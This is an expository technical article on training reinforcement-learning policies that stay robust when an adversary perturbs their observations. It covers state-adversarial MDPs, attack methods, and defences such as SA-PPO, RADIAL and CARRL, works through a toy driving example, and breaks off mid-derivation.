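# Counterfactual error objectives for policies that face adversarial observations

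## The setting: an agent that may be shown a false observation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. Observations come from sensors such as cameras and GPS receivers, and they can be false, either by accident or because someone has altered them. Counterfactual error objectives are training goals for agents that face deliberate alteration. They score a policy by the difference between its performance with true observations and with altered ones, and balance that difference against the reward the policy earns in ordinary use.

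In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues made small, calculated changes to the observations of trained agents, and the performance of policies from three standard training methods fell sharply. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark paper, credits them with the first systematic demonstration of the problem. The worry is greatest for machines that move among people. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a physically altered stop sign for a speed limit sign.

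### Policies and their value

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total.

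A policy $\pi$ picks an action in each state, or assigns a probability to each action. Its value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. For a policy that picks one action per state it satisfies

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s, \pi(s))}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

The policy's return, $J(\pi)$, is the average of this value over the possible starting states. When every observation is true, it is called the nominal return, and ordinary training looks for the policy that maximizes it. Such a policy needs no memory, because the current state contains all the information relevant to the future.

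### An adversary who changes only what the agent sees

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model. At each step the adversary sees the true state $s$ and hands the agent an observation $\nu(s)$, which may be some other state. The agent acts on what it receives. The reward and the next state still follow from the true state:

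$$V^{\pi,\nu}(s) = R(s, \pi(\nu(s))) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s, \pi(\nu(s)))}\left[V^{\pi,\nu}(s')\right].$$

Their example is a car with a small error in its satellite position. The car plans a route that would be sensible from the reported position, and hits a wall because it is actually somewhere else.

An adversary with unlimited power would make the problem trivial, so the model gives it a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change it may make to any component of an observation. Formally, $\|\nu(s) - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The agent meets the same limit from the other side. Having received an observation $o$, it can infer that the true state lies in the neighbourhood

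$$N(o) = \{\, s \in S : \|s - o\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The budget represents the changes that the agent could not detect. Belaire and colleagues give the example of a motorway, where a speed limit sign with the wrong number is in the neighbourhood, but a stop sign in its place probably is not, since a simple check would catch it. Budgets in experiments are small. Zhang and colleagues allowed a pixel's brightness to change by 1/255 of its range in Atari video games, and allowed changes of 0.075 on a normalised scale for Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

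A single bound $\varepsilon$ on the observation error is a crude description of what an adversary or a faulty sensor can do. In *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error to one component of Hopper's observation at a time. Their policy scored about 3,548 with true observations. It scored 3,584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, but only 415 with the same error in the torso's angular velocity. They propose budgets that vary with the state and the component. Most defences still use one fixed $\varepsilon$, and a result at that $\varepsilon$ may depend heavily on one or two sensitive components.

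The adversary changes only the observation, so it can do damage only by getting the agent to choose a poor action. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists this first among the model's properties. This property distinguishes the model from the older robust Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the true state but the world may behave worse than expected. It also means that an attack on observations is equivalent to a change of policy. An agent that follows $\pi$ under the adversary $\nu$ behaves exactly like an agent that sees the true state and follows the worse policy $\pi \circ \nu$, which takes the action $\pi(\nu(s))$ in state $s$.

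The worst-case return of a policy is its return against the most damaging adversary that the budget allows, and the return gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \min_{\nu} J(\pi \circ \nu).$$

The gap is never negative, since the adversary is free to leave every observation alone.

Part of the gap comes from neural networks, whose outputs can change sharply in response to changes that a person would not notice, but even a perfect network would not close it. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) worked out the optimal policy for a small grid with one goal and several traps, and stored it as a table, without a neural network. The agent reached the goal every time until an adversary reported a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, after which it repeatedly ran into a trap. It failed because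 the policy was optimal for a world in which the reported cell is the true one.

### The attacks used in tests

For a fixed policy, the adversary faces a Markov decision process of its own. Its states are the true states, its actions are the observations it may present, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. In a small grid one can solve this exactly. In larger tasks researchers have to approximate, and five attacks recur in their tests:

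- PGD (projected gradient descent) aims at the present decision. It uses the gradients of the victim's own network to find an observation that upsets the current choice of action.
- MAD (maximal action difference) aims at the largest possible change in the victim's action, whatever that change does to the reward.
- Robust SARSA aims at the action with the lowest long-run value, according to a separate value network that the attacker trains on the victim's behaviour.
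- SA-RL aims at the lowest total return over the whole episode, and uses an adversary that itself learns by reinforcement.
- PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) also aims at the lowest total return, but it learns in which direction to push the victim's behaviour and leaves the search for a suitable observation to a second component.

Zhang and colleagues introduced SA-RL in 2021 as the "optimal" attack, using quotation marks because an adversary that is itself a neural network is not guaranteed to be the worst one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gave the method its shorter name and introduced another attack, PA-AD, because of the size of what SA-RL has to learn. In an Atari game, SA-RL must learn to produce whole images, whereas there are at most 18 actions it could push the victim towards.

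Sun and colleagues also distinguish myopic attacks, which spoil each decision separately, from the strongest attack, which plans ahead and may allow a harmless action now if it leads the agent towards a trap. This distinction matters most when reading test results. PGD and MAD are myopic. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) also groups them as myopic. It describes MAD as reward-based, but MAD's inventors define it using only the change of action. Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD are adaptive attacks, which the tester must train afresh against each policy.

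The choice of attack greatly affects the measured return. Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a policy trained without a defence on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot in MuJoCo. It scored 7,117 with true observations and 5,486 under random noise of up to 0.15. With the same budget, MAD reduced its score to 1,836, Robust SARSA to 489, and the learned adversary to −660, with the robot running backwards. A stronger attack than those tested may exist. Apart from sampling noise, the measured worst-case return is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and the measured gap is a lower limit on the true gap.

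### A driver who cannot trust the view

An example with a single decision can show most of what the different objectives do. A driver looks at the road ahead and picks a speed. The next car is either far away (the state "far") or close by (the state "near"), with equal probability. The rewards are as follows.

| True state | Fast | Medium | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
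| Near | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

There is only one step, so the discount factor and the transition function have no effect. The adversary's budget is large enough to make either state look like the other, so both states are in the neighbourhood of either observation.

The ordinary best policy goes fast when the observation is "far" and slow when it is "near". With true observations it earns 10 half the time and 6 the other half, for a nominal return of 8. The adversary's best reply is to swap the two observations. On a clear road the driver then sees "near", goes slow and earns 6. With a car close by, the driver sees "far", goes fast and earns 0. The worst-case return is 3 and the return gap is 5.

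### What the driver can know

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent observes the state directly. If an adversary may have altered the observation, it is only evidence about the state. The standard model for this setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a probability $P(o \mid s)$ of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the adversary follows a fixed rule, the agent's problem is a POMDP whose observation probabilities come from that rule.

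An agent in a POMDP does best to act on a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the true states that may lie behind what it has observed. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts which state the world has probably moved to, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that would have produced this observation.

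Suppose the driver knows that the adversary never alters the view of a clear road and disguises a close car half the time. A driver who sees "far" should then believe that the road is clear with probability 2/3. Going fast has an expected reward of about 6.7, medium speed 7.7, slow 6 and stopping 1. Medium speed is therefore the best choice, even though it would not be the best if the driver knew which state the road was in. A driver who assumes the view is accurate would go fast.

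The driver can't know the observation probabilities in advance, because they are not a fixed property of a sensor. The adversary picks its rule knowing the driver's policy. If the driver settles on medium speed at "far" and slow at "near", the adversary gains by making clear roads look "near" as well, because on a clear road slow earns 6 and medium earns 9. The driver's old belief is then wrong. Zhang and colleagues had this difficulty in mind in 2020 when they wrote that POMDPs cannot describe the worst case. Their later theorem is compatible with that statement because it holds the adversary fixed.

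One cautious approach is to track a set of possible states instead of assigning them probabilities. Venkatesh and colleagues use "belief" for the set of true states consistent with everything the agent has observed and done so far. For the driver, that set is {far, near} whatever the view, and finding it requires no assumption about the adversary beyond its budget. A probabilistic belief also requires a guess about how the adversary behaves, so it can be wrong in ways the set cannot.

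### Two comparisons under one name

Counterfactual error measures how much worse the agent did because its observation was false. Measuring this requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual outcome. The literature uses two different counterfactuals, and often describes both in the same words.

The first comparison holds the true state fixed and asks what the agent would have earned in that state had it seen truly. For a single decision with true state $s$ and observation $o$ it is

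$$E_{\text{state}} = R(s, \pi(s)) - R(s, \pi(o)).$$

Suppose a car is close but the driver sees "far". The driver goes fast and earns 0, but would have gone slow and earned 6 with a true observation, so the error is 6 − 0 = 6. When the road is clear but the driver sees "near", the driver goes slow and earns 6 instead of 10, so the error is 10 − 6 = 4. The return gap is the average of the two errors, 5. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 bound on the damage an adversary can do uses the same comparison, between $V^{\pi}(s)$ and the value under attack at the same true state. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also uses it, as nominal minus worst-case return for one policy.

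The second comparison holds the observation fixed and asks what the agent would have earned had that observation been true:

$$E_{\text{obs}} = R(o, \pi(o)) - R(s, \pi(o)).$$

The comparison now keeps the action the same and changes the state. When a close car looks far away, the driver goes fast, which would have earned 10 on a clear road but actually earns 0, so the error is 10 − 0 = 10. Belaire and colleagues define regret this way, as the value of the observed state without an adversary minus its value with one, because an agent has access only to observed states when it decides. The adversarial counterfactual error of Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham also starts from the observation, but replaces the single hidden state with a belief.

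Subtracting one formula from the other shows what separates them:

$$E_{\text{obs}} - E_{\text{state}} = R(o, \pi(o)) - R(s, \pi(s)).$$

The right-hand side is the reward for seeing the pretended state correctly minus the reward for seeing the real state correctly. For the close car that looks far, it is 10 − 6 = 4. So 4 of the 10 units in the second comparison arise because a road with a car on it yields less reward than an empty one, not because the agent was deceived, and no defence could have recovered them.

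The second comparison can also be negative when the adversary does harm. Suppose a driver goes fast on "far" and medium on "near". On a clear road that looks near, this driver earns 9 but would have earned 10 with a true view, so the deception reduced the reward by 1. Measured from the observation, the error is 5 − 9 = −4, because medium speed earned 4 more than it would have if the road had been as it looked. An objective that minimised this error would count the successful attack in the policy's favour. Taking the largest error over the neighbourhood avoids this because the neighbourhood includes the observed state, where the error is zero.

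For the ordinary policy, the errors in the second comparison are 10 and 0, which also average to 5. The two comparisons have the same average only because the adversary in this example swaps two equally common states, so each view turns up as often as before and the extra terms cancel. If the road were clear four times out of five, the first comparison would average 4.4 and the second 2. If it were clear one time in five, the averages would be 5.6 and 8. Training a policy to reduce one kind of error may therefore do little to reduce the other, and only the first kind averages to the return gap that the tests measure.

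### Why low error is not enough

If a policy takes the same action whatever it observes, a false observation cannot change what it does, so its error under the first comparison is zero in every state and its return gap is also zero. For a driver who always stops, the second comparison gives zero too, because stopping earns 1 on either kind of road. Always stopping is therefore perfect by either measure of error, even though it earns 1 and the ordinary policy earns 3 even under attack.

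Several policies for the driver, each with one action per view, show how return and error come apart.

| On "far" | On "near" | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Fast | Medium | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Medium | Slow | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Medium | Medium | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Slow | Slow | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stop | Stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last three rows have the same gap but very different returns. The second comparison only partly distinguishes them. It is zero for always slow and always stop, whose returns are the same on both roads, but for always medium it is 4 when a close car looks far and −4 when a clear road looks near. An objective that uses the larger of these errors would penalize always medium by 4, even though no adversary can lower its return.

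Ignoring the observation is sometimes sensible. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state environment in which the adversary reduces the ordinary best policy's total reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random in every state is unaffected and still earns some reward. In the driver's case, always going at medium speed lowers the nominal return by 1 but raises the worst-case return from 3 to 7. Error alone cannot distinguish that choice from stopping in the road.

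The error therefore has to enter the objective next to the return, usually as

$$\text{nominal return} - \lambda \times \text{error},$$

where the robustness weight $\lambda$ sets how much a unit of error counts. With the return gap as the error, the ordinary policy scores $8 - 5\lambda$, medium on "far" with slow on "near" scores $7.5 - 2\lambda$, and always medium scores 7. Among policies that fix one action for each view, the ordinary one is best while $\lambda$ is below 1/6, the mixed one between 1/6 and 1/4, and always medium above that. Always stopping scores 1 at every weight and never wins.

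## Penalising different actions at similar observations: SA-PPO and RADIAL

Training directly on the return gap takes a lot of computation, because the gap depends on the worst adversary for the current policy, and the policy changes at every training step. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues avoided searching for the worst adversary by penalising a policy for acting differently at observations that an adversary could swap for one another. This works because an adversary can lower the return only by changing the policy's actions.

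### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Zhang and colleagues call their model the state-adversarial Markov decision process. With a single budget $\varepsilon$, the observations that the adversary may present in state $s$ are those in the neighbourhood $N(s)$, since distance is the same in both directions. The worst-case value of a fixed policy then satisfies

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in N(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[V^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s')\right] \right].$$

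The false observation $\hat{s}$ appears only in the action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that this equation has a single solution. In a small problem, you can find it by repeated substitution, starting from any guess for the values, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that the state-adversarial version need not have one, at least among memoryless policies, which look only at the current observation. In the driver's problem, a policy must go fast at both views to guarantee 10 on a clear road, but must go slow at both views to guarantee 6 behind a close car. No policy does both, so the best choice depends on how often each state occurs.

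The standard algorithms improve a policy one state at a time, and they assume that a change in one state leaves the choices in other states free. Here a new action at the view "far" alters the worst-case value in both states. Zhang and colleagues noted a year later that their first paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving the model. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a refinement that does have a best policy, because its adversary can make only changes that leave the optimal action the same.

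### Bounding the return gap by the change in actions

Without a way to compute the best policy, Zhang and colleagues looked for a quantity that limits the return gap and is easy to reduce. They measured how far a false observation can move the policy's action probabilities, using the total variation distance:

$$D(s) = \max_{\hat{s} \in N(s)} \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \right|.$$

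The distance runs from 0, when the action probabilities are identical, to 1, when the two observations lead to entirely different actions. If a driver goes fast with probability 0.9 at one observation and 0.7 at the other, and otherwise goes at medium speed, the distance is 0.2.

An attack on observations is equivalent to a change of policy, so the return gap is the difference in return between two policies in the same environment. The bound follows in two steps from a general inequality for such differences that Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward and $d^{\pi}$ the distribution of states that the policy visits with true observations, with later visits discounted.

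- In state $s$ the attack moves at most $D(s)$ of the probability from some actions to others. Each unit moved can at worst turn a reward of $R_{\max}$ into $-R_{\max}$, so the immediate loss is at most $2R_{\max}D(s)$. The discount weights over a whole episode sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives a total of at most $\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}[D(s)]$.
- The changed actions also lead to different states, where later rewards may be lower. This adds at most $\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}[D(s)]$.

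The sum of the two is

$$J(\pi) - \min_{\nu} J(\pi \circ \nu) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[D(s)\right].$$

Andam and colleagues gave this form in 2026. The original paper had the constant $2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]R_{\max}$, which is slightly too small because the immediate loss in the derivation was missing a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. Andam and colleagues also replaced the largest value of $D(s)$ over all states with its average over the states visited, which is what the training programs compute.

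With these rewards, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no gap can exceed 200. A constant of 20,000 makes the bound reach 200 at an average divergence of only 1%, so the bound adds no guarantee for most trained policies.

In some environments, however, the bound is not badly loose. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a path and −1 per step forever after falling off, and an attack raises its chance of stepping off from zero to 1% per step. The value of its policy drops from 100 to about 0.5, which is roughly half the loss that the bound permits. If the ground beside the path were level, the same 1% would not lower the value at all. The bound has to cover both cases because it depends only on the size of the change in action and the largest possible reward.

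### The penalties in SA-PPO and SA-DQN

The bound suggests a penalty but is little help in choosing its weight. Andam and colleagues note that earlier work generally left the theoretical constants out of the training objective, because such large weights would make the penalty dominate the ordinary return. Developers instead choose the robustness weight $\lambda$ by trial and error.

SA-PPO adds the penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. It minimises

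$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ \max_{\hat{s} \in N(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big) \right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, another measure of the difference between two distributions, replaces total variation because it is easier to compute for robot control. A robot control policy usually outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$ and adds Gaussian noise with a covariance $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the state. The divergence is then $\frac{1}{2}(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat{s}))^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat{s}))$, which is half the squared distance between the two mean actions, measured relative to the noise. A small divergence still guarantees a small total variation distance, because that distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$.

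Each training step has to find the neighbouring observation at which the actions differ most. Zhang and colleagues did this in two ways. The first is a gradient search with added noise, which is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the true observation, so the gradient there gives no direction to follow. The second is to compute a guaranteed upper limit on the divergence over the whole neighbourhood, which is slower but cannot miss a bad observation.

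For tasks with a short list of actions, SA-DQN applies the same idea to deep Q-learning (DQN). A DQN agent learns an action value $Q(s,a)$, the return it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and picks the action with the highest value. If $a^*$ is its choice at the true observation, the penalty is

$$\max\left\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in N(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \left[ Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*) \right],\; -c \right\}.$$

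The penalty falls as $a^*$ scores further above the highest-scoring other action under the worst false observation, and stops falling once the difference reaches the margin $c$.

Researchers still use the SA-PPO penalty. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines it with altered training inputs and a second penalty for random small changes. Training begins without the smoothness constraint so that the policy can learn the task first.

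### RADIAL: training on the worst probabilities

RADIAL (Robust Adversarial Loss) puts the false observation inside the ordinary training loss. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang et al., 2020) starts from certified bounds, which are limits on a network's output that hold for every observation in the neighbourhood.

Their usual method is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input component with the interval from $x - \varepsilon$ to $x + \varepsilon$ and computes the resulting intervals layer by layer through the network. If a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$ and each input can change by up to 0.1, the unit's output can change by at most 0.5. The method takes little computation and never underestimates the possible change, but it often overestimates it. For example, if two units copy $x$ and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true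 result is always zero, but interval propagation treats the copies as independent and returns a range from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$.

The training loss mixes an ordinary term with an adversarial one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}} + (1-\kappa)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

Ordinary training corresponds to $\kappa = 1$, so a lower $\kappa$ gives robustness more weight.

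For PPO, the adversarial term is the usual loss with different probabilities in it. PPO scores each action by its advantage $A$, the amount by which its expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state, and makes actions with positive advantage more likely. RADIAL-PPO replaces the probability of each sampled action with

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \underline{\pi}(a \mid s) & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\ \overline{\pi}(a \mid s) & \text{if } A < 0,\end{cases}$$

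where $\underline{\pi}$ and $\overline{\pi}$ are the certified lower and upper bounds. Good actions thus get the lowest probability that a false observation could give them, and bad actions the highest. The result is at least as large as the loss under any single false observation, so reducing it limits them all.

Suppose a driver chooses medium speed with probability 0.8, fast with 0.1 and slow with 0.1, and the advantages are 0.5, −3 and −1. The average advantage is zero. If the bounds allow the probability of medium to fall to 0.5, fast to rise to 0.3 and slow to rise to 0.2, the average under the worst probabilities is −0.85. The fast action accounts for 0.6 of this 0.85 drop, although its probability rose by only 0.2 while that of medium fell by 0.3. Each change in probability is therefore weighted by the action's advantage in the true state, unlike in SA-PPO.

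Oikarinen and colleagues found a different adversarial term more effective for DQN. The certified bounds give each action value a range, and a false observation can change the agent's choice only if the range of some other action $y$ overlaps that of the chosen action $a$. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y} Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y) \cdot \max\left(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\right)\right],$$

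where $Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)$ is the amount by which $a$ is better than $y$ at the true observation, or zero if it is not better. On the driver's clear road the values are 10 for fast, 9 for medium, 6 for slow and 1 for stop. If every value could shift by 2 in either direction, medium would add 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 to the loss, slow 4 × 2 = 8, and stop nothing. Medium overlaps more with fast than slow does, but mistaking fast for medium costs little. The margin also grows with the difference in value, whereas SA-DQN demands a lead of 1 even between actions whose values differ by less, which can distort the values themselves.

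### The original tests

Both approaches worked well in the first comparisons. Oikarinen and colleagues tested agents on four Atari games under the PGD attack. The defended agents had been trained to withstand changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. The average scores in RoadRunner, a chase game, were as follows.

| Agent | True observations | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
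| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL-DQN also took less time to train than SA-DQN, 17 hours compared with 35. Its training started from an ordinary agent that was already trained and slowly raised the budget from zero.

The results on simulated robots were more mixed. On Walker2D, a two-legged walker, the MAD attack with a budget of 0.075 cut plain PPO's score from 3,635 to 1,283, SA-PPO's from 3,776 to 3,264, and RADIAL-PPO's from 5,252 to 4,475. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO scored about 4,175 both with true observations and under attack at a budget of 0.15. Plain PPO scored higher than either defended policy with true observations (5,566) and at a budget of 0.075 (5,179), and fell behind only at 0.15 (1,484).

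PGD and MAD are myopic attacks, so these figures are weak evidence of how the policies would perform against an adversary that plans ahead. When Andam and colleagues ran a retest with adaptive attacks in 2026, a Walker2d policy trained with the SA-PPO penalty dropped from 6,129 to 401.

### Consistent actions need not be safe ones

The main objection to penalising changes of action is that the size of a change is a poor measure of the harm it does. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home. Both are safe when observations are accurate, but one passes close to a bomb. A penalty can keep deviations small on either route, but on the dangerous one even a very small deviation is enough to reach the bomb. The policy is vulnerable because it chose that route, and smoothing the network will not change the choice.

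The driver's problem shows the same fault. When both road states are equally common, the return gap is 5 for the policy that drives fast on "far" and slow on "near", 3 for fast with medium, and 2 for medium with slow. All three policies take different actions at the two views, so each has a total variation penalty of 1. Maximising nominal return minus $\lambda$ times this penalty selects the ordinary policy until $\lambda$ reaches 1, and then switches to always medium. It never selects medium with slow, which was the best compromise at some weights when the error was the return gap.

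Now suppose the road is clear 95% of the time. Always going fast earns 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, and always going at medium speed earns 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 5 = 8.8. Neither policy ever changes its action, so neither incurs a penalty. The ordinary policy earns 9.8 before its penalty of $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3, the best policy is to go fast whatever the driver sees, even when a close car is clearly visible.

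Trained agents can fail in a similar way. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the margin in RADIAL-DQN from half the difference in action values to three quarters, the RoadRunner agent became perfectly consistent but lost almost nine tenths of its score, getting 4,870 both with true observations and at every attack strength. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, SA-DQN had an action certification rate of 100%, meaning the bounds proved at every step that no change within 1/255 could alter its action. It still scored lower under attack than RADIAL-DQN, which had a certification rate of 99.8% (30.0 against 33.35).

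A policy can also have a high certification rate but remain uncertified at the few steps that matter. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that changing one action early in an episode can change the rest of the episode entirely. They proposed another measure, greedy worst-case reward, which is the reward the agent earns if at each step it takes the lowest-valued action that the bounds cannot rule out. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN had about 60% of its actions certified and scored 44,300 under PGD, but its greedy worst-case reward was zero, while RADIAL-DQN's was 45,770. The bounds may admit actions that no false observation could actually cause, so the zero is a warning rather than proof that an attack could reduce the reward that far. PGD can instead underestimate the possible harm, because it aims only to change the action. In several tests a stronger PGD attack slightly raised the score, presumably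 because the new action was better than the old one.

One reply is to weight the penalty by value. Both forms of RADIAL do this, using either the advantage or the difference in action values. Liang and colleagues make the penalty stronger in states where the choice of action matters most for later reward. Another reply is to combine RADIAL's advantage term with the SA-PPO penalty. The advantage term estimates the loss from a changed action by assuming that the agent behaves normally afterwards, so it misses the losses that build up as repeated attacks push the agent into unfamiliar states. Andam and colleagues derived a bound on the return gap that contains both terms, which helps to explain why adding the penalty to RADIAL improves its results.

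These replies correct the penalty for a changed action, but they do not stop the driver from going fast when a car is close. An idealised RADIAL that averages nominal and worst-case return with $\kappa = 0.5$, the setting that Oikarinen and colleagues used for PPO, still prefers always driving fast. With the road clear 95% of the time, that policy scores 9.5, compared with 9.15 for driving fast on "far" and medium on "near", and 7.75 for the ordinary policy. Penalising the return gap leads to the same choice at any weight above about 0.21, because always driving fast has no gap and no policy has a higher worst-case return. The close car is too rare to change which policy scores best under an average. To account for it, the objective has to depend on the worst state that could have produced an observation, however rarely that state occurs.

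## Maximising the worst case: CARRL and WocaR

A maximin objective ranks choices by their worst possible outcome. Work on adversarial observations uses it in two forms, which can recommend different behaviour. For whole policies, it selects the one with the highest worst-case return:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} J(\pi \circ \nu).$$

For a single decision, it selects the action whose lowest value over the neighbourhood of the observation is highest:

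$$a^*(o) = \arg\max_{a} \min_{s \in N(o)} Q(s,a).$$

In the driver's problem, with both road states equally common, the policy form always selects medium, which averages 7 under any attack. No policy can guarantee a higher average, because an adversary can show "far" every time and no single speed averages more than 7. The single-decision form compares the lowest reward of each speed, which is 0 for fast, 5 for medium, 6 for slow and 1 for stopping, so it selects slow whatever the driver sees. Slow gives up 4 points on a clear road and averages only 6, but it never earns less than 6, whereas medium earns 5 behind a close car.

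The policy form averages over starting states, so it still selects always driving fast when the road is clear 95% of the time. The single-decision form selects driving slowly, no matter how rare close cars are.

### Why the policy form is hard to train

The worst adversary depends on the policy, so every policy update can change which adversary is worst. Suppose the driver starts with the ordinary policy and the adversary responds by swapping the two views. The driver can then learn to reverse the policy, going slow on "far" and fast on "near", and earn 8 again. The adversary's best reply is now to report the truth, which reduces the driver's return to 3. If each side keeps giving its best reply to the other's last move, they cycle and never reach the always-medium policy.

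*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the defender's problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds with full knowledge of it. The attacker's problem is comparatively easy, because standard methods find the best attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time. The defender's problem is harder, because the defender has to anticipate the best attack on every policy it might choose.

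Zhang and colleagues approached this in 2021 with ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL adversary. PA-ATLA uses a PA-AD adversary instead. Both methods need extra experience to train the adversary. Liang and colleagues report that on Hopper they took 5 million steps and more than five hours, compared with 2 million steps and three hours for SA-PPO. A learned adversary may also miss the worst attack, so that the agent trains against too weak an opponent.

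Evidence conflicts on whether such agents cope with attacks they have not met. Belaire and colleagues reported that random noise of 0.15 reduced a PA-ATLA agent's score on HalfCheetah from 6,289 to 3,414. Liang and colleagues reported the same score without noise, but 6,215 with random noise of the same size.

### CARRL: the best guaranteed action

CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning) avoids the moving adversary by leaving training unchanged. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) takes a DQN agent that has learned its action values from true observations and changes only how it picks actions after training, using the single-decision form of maximin.

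Finding the exact minimum over the neighbourhood takes too long for a robot that has to act in real time, so CARRL computes a certified lower bound. Its networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. For each unit, the algorithm works out the range of inputs that the neighbourhood allows. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is linear over that range and adds no error to the bound. If the range runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, CARRL encloses the output between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$. For a range from −1 to 3, the slope is 0.75, and the lower line gives −0.75 at an input of −1, where the unit outputs 0. Larger budgets widen the ranges and increase this error.

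Once lines have replaced the units, the lower bound is a linear function of the observation, with weights $w_a$ and a constant $c_a$ for each action. Its minimum over the neighbourhood has a simple formula:

$$\underline{Q}(o,a) = w_a \cdot o + c_a - \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, |w_{a,i}|.$$

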